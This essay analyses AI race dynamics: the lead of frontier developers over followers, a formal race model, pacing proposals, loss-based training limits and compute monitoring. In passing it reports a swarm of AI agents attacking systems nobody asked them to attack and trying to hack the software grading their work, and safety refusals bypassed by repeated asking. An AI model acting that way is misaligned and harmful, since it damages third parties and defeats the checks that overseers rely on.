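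### Why the gap might narrow

China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's H100 but rely on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Chinese alternative, SMIC, has lower yields and worse performance. The project expects China to make significant numbers of home-grown chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of the export controls stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. With weak enforcement, it thinks the American lead could fall to almost nothing by 2030. The project's timetable for Chinese chips would be too slow if a near-frontier model were trained before 2029 entirely on chips made from Chinese wafers.

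Smuggled and rented chips, which Epoch AI lists as ways for Chinese companies to get more compute, could help sooner. A company that rents chips in another country doesn't have to move any hardware across a border. If Chinese companies train larger models than their known chip supplies would allow, that would be a sign that they are using these sources.

Followers may also find new things to copy or buy. Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, such as simulated software that an agent learns to use. Lambert says the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Followers don't need access to the leader's model to do this, so a crackdown on distillation wouldn't stop it. If followers are gaining ability this way, and not just training for tests, their lag should shrink on private benchmarks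 as well as public ones.

The gap could also narrow because the leaders slow down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded that Anthropic was eager to work on shared measures, but thought that loss alone had drawbacks as a limit. If the leaders stopped at such a limit for four months and followers kept going, a five-month lag could shrink to one month without the followers becoming more efficient.

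## What does a short lead mean for plans that rely on a careful developer?

Some of the companies that build frontier models say the technology could cause a catastrophe. They justify building it by arguing that a careful developer at or near the front can make the outcome safer. The length of the lead such a developer needs depends on how it plans to use that lead.

The most demanding plan is to get ahead and then use the lead for safety work. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement of why it builds frontier models, Anthropic argued that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study those problems. Anthropic had already used one lead this way. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to customers only once the gap to other companies' public models had narrowed. *Claude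 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about a later launch, reports that Amodei gave the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public promise, and by 2026 it was advancing the frontier itself.

A developer can also try to set norms for the rest of the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety methods, and they copy responsible practices because those practices attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This plan depends more on influence than on the length of the lead. It works best when the developer is ahead, but Amodei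 admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with compatible values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. This promise is hard to apply when several companies are within weeks of each other, because none is clearly the one to assist and each probably considers itself the careful one.

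### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much safety competing teams would choose under simple assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1.
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
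- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back only if s is no more than Δ ÷ e, which gives the leader's best choice:

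safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead halves, the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2 instead, the leader chooses full safety. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival amounts to a promise of low enmity.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team instead chooses a safety level equal to the spread of possible capabilities divided by the number of teams and by enmity. With a spread of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. When the same teams know every team's capability, the average safety level falls to about 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. Information makes the race more dangerous because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

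If every team knows where the others stand, efficient small teams behind the runner-up don't affect the leader's choice, but if nobody knows who is ahead, each additional team makes the race more dangerous. Real companies are somewhere in between, since they can test each other's released models but can only guess at the unreleased ones.

The model assumes a single winner, treats safety work purely as a disadvantage, and leaves out copying and agreements between teams. In practice, customers avoid AI systems that misbehave, so some safety work is commercially worthwhile. The model's percentages are only illustrations, but the link between a short lead and weak precautions is plausible wherever coming first matters a great deal.

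### A four-month lead and six months of work

Suppose a developer has a four-month lead and thinks its newest model needs six months of safety work before the developer builds anything stronger. If it stops all other development, its rival catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the safety work is done.

The leader could try to slow the rival to two thirds of its normal pace for the whole six months. Alternatively, they could agree that the rival will continue for four months and then stop for two. The pause would be short, but the rival would have to stop just as it caught up, and trust that the leader had stopped too. If neither option worked, the leader could do four months of the work and leave out the rest, which might be acceptable if it knew which third mattered least.

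The leader could also keep developing more slowly while the safety work goes on. If the rival continues at the pace the leader used to keep, then:

months available = lead ÷ (1 − leader's share of its normal pace)

| Leader's pace during the work | 1-month lead lasts | 4-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
| A third of normal | 1.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
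| Half of normal | 2 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters of normal | 4 months | 16 months | 24 months |

If the leader in the example slows to a third of its normal pace, it gets exactly the six months it needs. But doing so uses up its lead, leaving none for the next model.

AI agents could do some of the safety work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AIs do most or all of it, how much time they have still matters. If agents cut the work in the example from six months to three, the leader could finish with a month to spare. But if agents also doubled the rival's pace, the rival would catch up in two months, and the leader would again have only two thirds of the time it needed.

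### Whose lag matters?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what leading in AI means: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. It also matters which competitors a developer is ahead of. At the highest capability level in the earlier comparison of release dates, OpenAI and Anthropic arrived on the same day, so neither had a lead that would have let it slow down. Moonshot's efficiency did not cause this, and the two leaders would have been just as close if every small developer had closed down in 2025.

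The more rich companies join an agreement to stop, the more its length depends on how soon small teams outside it catch up. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to stop at that level, Google would have caught up in two weeks. If Google had joined them, they would have had two months before Meta caught up, and if Meta had joined too, more than five months before Moonshot did.

### The defenders' window

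Followers also determine when a dangerous capability becomes available to nearly everyone. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. The safeguards in the open models that AISI tested barely hindered its work. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

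Defenders' head start depends on when they get the leader's model. Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview about five months before the open model GLM-5.3 could build similar attacks. Defenders who had to wait for Fable 5 had about three months.

The fixes also have to reach users within that time. This is hard because a published fix reveals the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A few months may be enough for a browser that updates itself but is too short for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years.

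Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways for the largest developers to share information about dangerous capabilities, and require those developers to assess what would happen if the capabilities spread. This plan only requires a dangerous capability to appear first at a company that looks for it and reports it. The company's lead over its nearest rival can be six months or a week, because defenders have until the capability becomes widely available to prepare. Small-team efficiency shortens that time, so it harms this plan more than it harms the plan for a careful developer to use up its lead, which the other big companies already threaten.

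### Proposals to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the software that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

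Under the plan, companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic has committed to the first step on its own. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would also include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to a commenter on backslashN's post, Anthropic has voluntarily delayed a pre-training run until January 2027.

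Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If only democracies slow down, a year's delay shortens their lead by a year over any follower that keeps its pace. The lead of 12 to 24 months over China that Anthropic hopes for would be long enough for that, but the four to seven months in most recent estimates wouldn't. If leaders that are six months ahead slowed to half their normal pace, they would lose their lead after a year, having delayed their own progress by only six months.

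A short lead is less of a problem for these plans if followers depend heavily on copying. The follower in the earlier example, with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fifth of its staff, could progress at only about 43% of the leader's usual speed by itself. If the leaders went at half speed, it would catch up on the methods they had already found and then slow down too. A richer follower with a good research team might not slow down.

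China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) interprets this response as opposition to American containment and says it might change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. It also notes that not every American developer supported pacing, and that a single major defector could leave almost as much risk as before. Companies may need the government's help even to reach an agreement, since antitrust law could prevent one. In September, President Trump showed no interest, but the White House has since issued an accord recommending measures similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

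In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, work only because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf's argument is a good objection to voluntary pacing but not to pacing by law, which Amodei now also supports.

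### Limits on pre-training loss

An agreement needs a quantity to limit. An older proposal, by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, used tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed them, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause too. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, bases the limits on pre-training loss instead. Averaged over the tokens in a text, this is also called log-perplexity:

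log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log p(correct token)

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, which developers may not be testing for, to appear when this number falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, a model at that level gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 50%. One milestone for lifting a limit could be developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring models' written reasoning.

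Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each make a total error of 70. If the first splits it into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second wrongly seems much closer to the limit. One fix is to divide by the number of characters instead and test every model on the same text.

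Kaplan's objections, described in the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026), are harder to fix. Because loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

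Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the open frontier. A cap could therefore slow progress by at most roughly half, with an uncertainty range of a quarter to two thirds. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to closed models, or to a world where the cap leads companies to put all their effort into post-training.

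A cap also shrinks the leaders' advantage in pre-training, even if everyone complies, because companies below the limit can keep going until they reach it. When the limit rises, several companies might start level, which is the most dangerous position in the race model. Pachocki accepts that publishing loss figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and in the race model such knowledge makes everyone less careful. However, the model doesn't include agreements between companies, which can hardly agree on a limit without knowing who is near it.

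Followers outside the agreement could benefit from research that continues under the cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep finding better methods that they weren't allowed to use. An outsider could steal these methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to jump ahead. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay is useful and companies could improve the rules later, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress too.

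That means deciding what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade, but it would restrict safety research and customers' access. Their narrower definition exempts some of that work and counts doubtful cases as capabilities research. It mostly leaves out activities that need little compute, which makes the rule practical. But many useful training methods took little compute to invent, and such methods can spread to followers most easily.

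### Can governments still monitor compute?

Many proposals for international agreements rely on finding the large clusters of chips that frontier training needs. Most recent Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train, which backslashN considers very bad news for such proposals. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to use it.

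At a quarter of their peak speed, about 50,000 H100 chips could carry out 10^26 operations in three months, and about 13,000 could do it in a year. About 4,000 could carry out 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, and that is only twice as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. A fixed limit also becomes less useful over time. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 3 × 10^24 in two years, slightly less than V3's pre-training took. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor a growing number of smaller clusters.

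The commenter who mentioned Anthropic's delayed run partly answers this by suggesting that the most dangerous models may be exceptions that still need much more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. These figures are guesses. A secret project would also need compute for experiments, unless other developers had published the methods. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch a project to advance the frontier than one that only repeats a known result. Under Plan A, which makes the methods public, the second kind of project is the main danger. Another commenter concludes that a pause under that plan couldn't last as long as its designers hoped.

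### Lengthening the lead, or managing without one

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter export controls on chips in July 2026. By the earlier formula, doubling the compute gap would add three to five months to a follower's lag, depending on whether the follower's own compute keeps growing, which is a lot compared with current lags. But the controls don't slow American rivals, and they may make China less willing to reach any agreement. In the race model, safety is the lead divided by enmity, so a policy that raises both by half leaves safety unchanged. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating. The case for this is that China has more reason to accept a deal if it can't expect to win the race, but a country that feels contained may prefer to race anyway.

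Better security protects the lead a company already has. A thief who copies a model's weights ends that lead immediately, faster than any competitor could through efficient engineering. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways to steal them. The usual objection is that strict security slows a company's own researchers, who can no longer share ideas freely. Security also can't stop competitors from finding the same methods themselves. But it matters more when a company deliberately slows down, because the company then has stronger methods and models than it is using, and without good security the slowdown could help whoever steals them.

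Distillers are hard to tell from ordinary customers, but limits on distillation could be worthwhile even if they only partly work. The crackdown in the earlier example added nearly three months to a follower's lag, and even one more month would help defenders.

Delaying release keeps the model away from distillers and can give selected defenders a head start. But it costs revenue and hides the frontier from the public and from defenders who weren't selected. It also doesn't slow the race if the developer uses the model internally to build the next one. Larsen and colleagues add that held-back capabilities pile up just as unused methods do. A delay is most useful when the developer tells governments and defenders what the model can do and limits its own use of it. Sudden government bans are a cruder form of delay. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser,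 2026) describes how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June, so defenders lost access too.

Early defence is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on who is ahead. Software companies can use the best available models to find flaws in their products, and AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. Attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed, and in areas such as biology a defence may take years to develop, so early defence is a poor substitute for delaying the most dangerous capabilities. But it needs no agreement with a rival and remains useful if a follower catches up sooner than expected.
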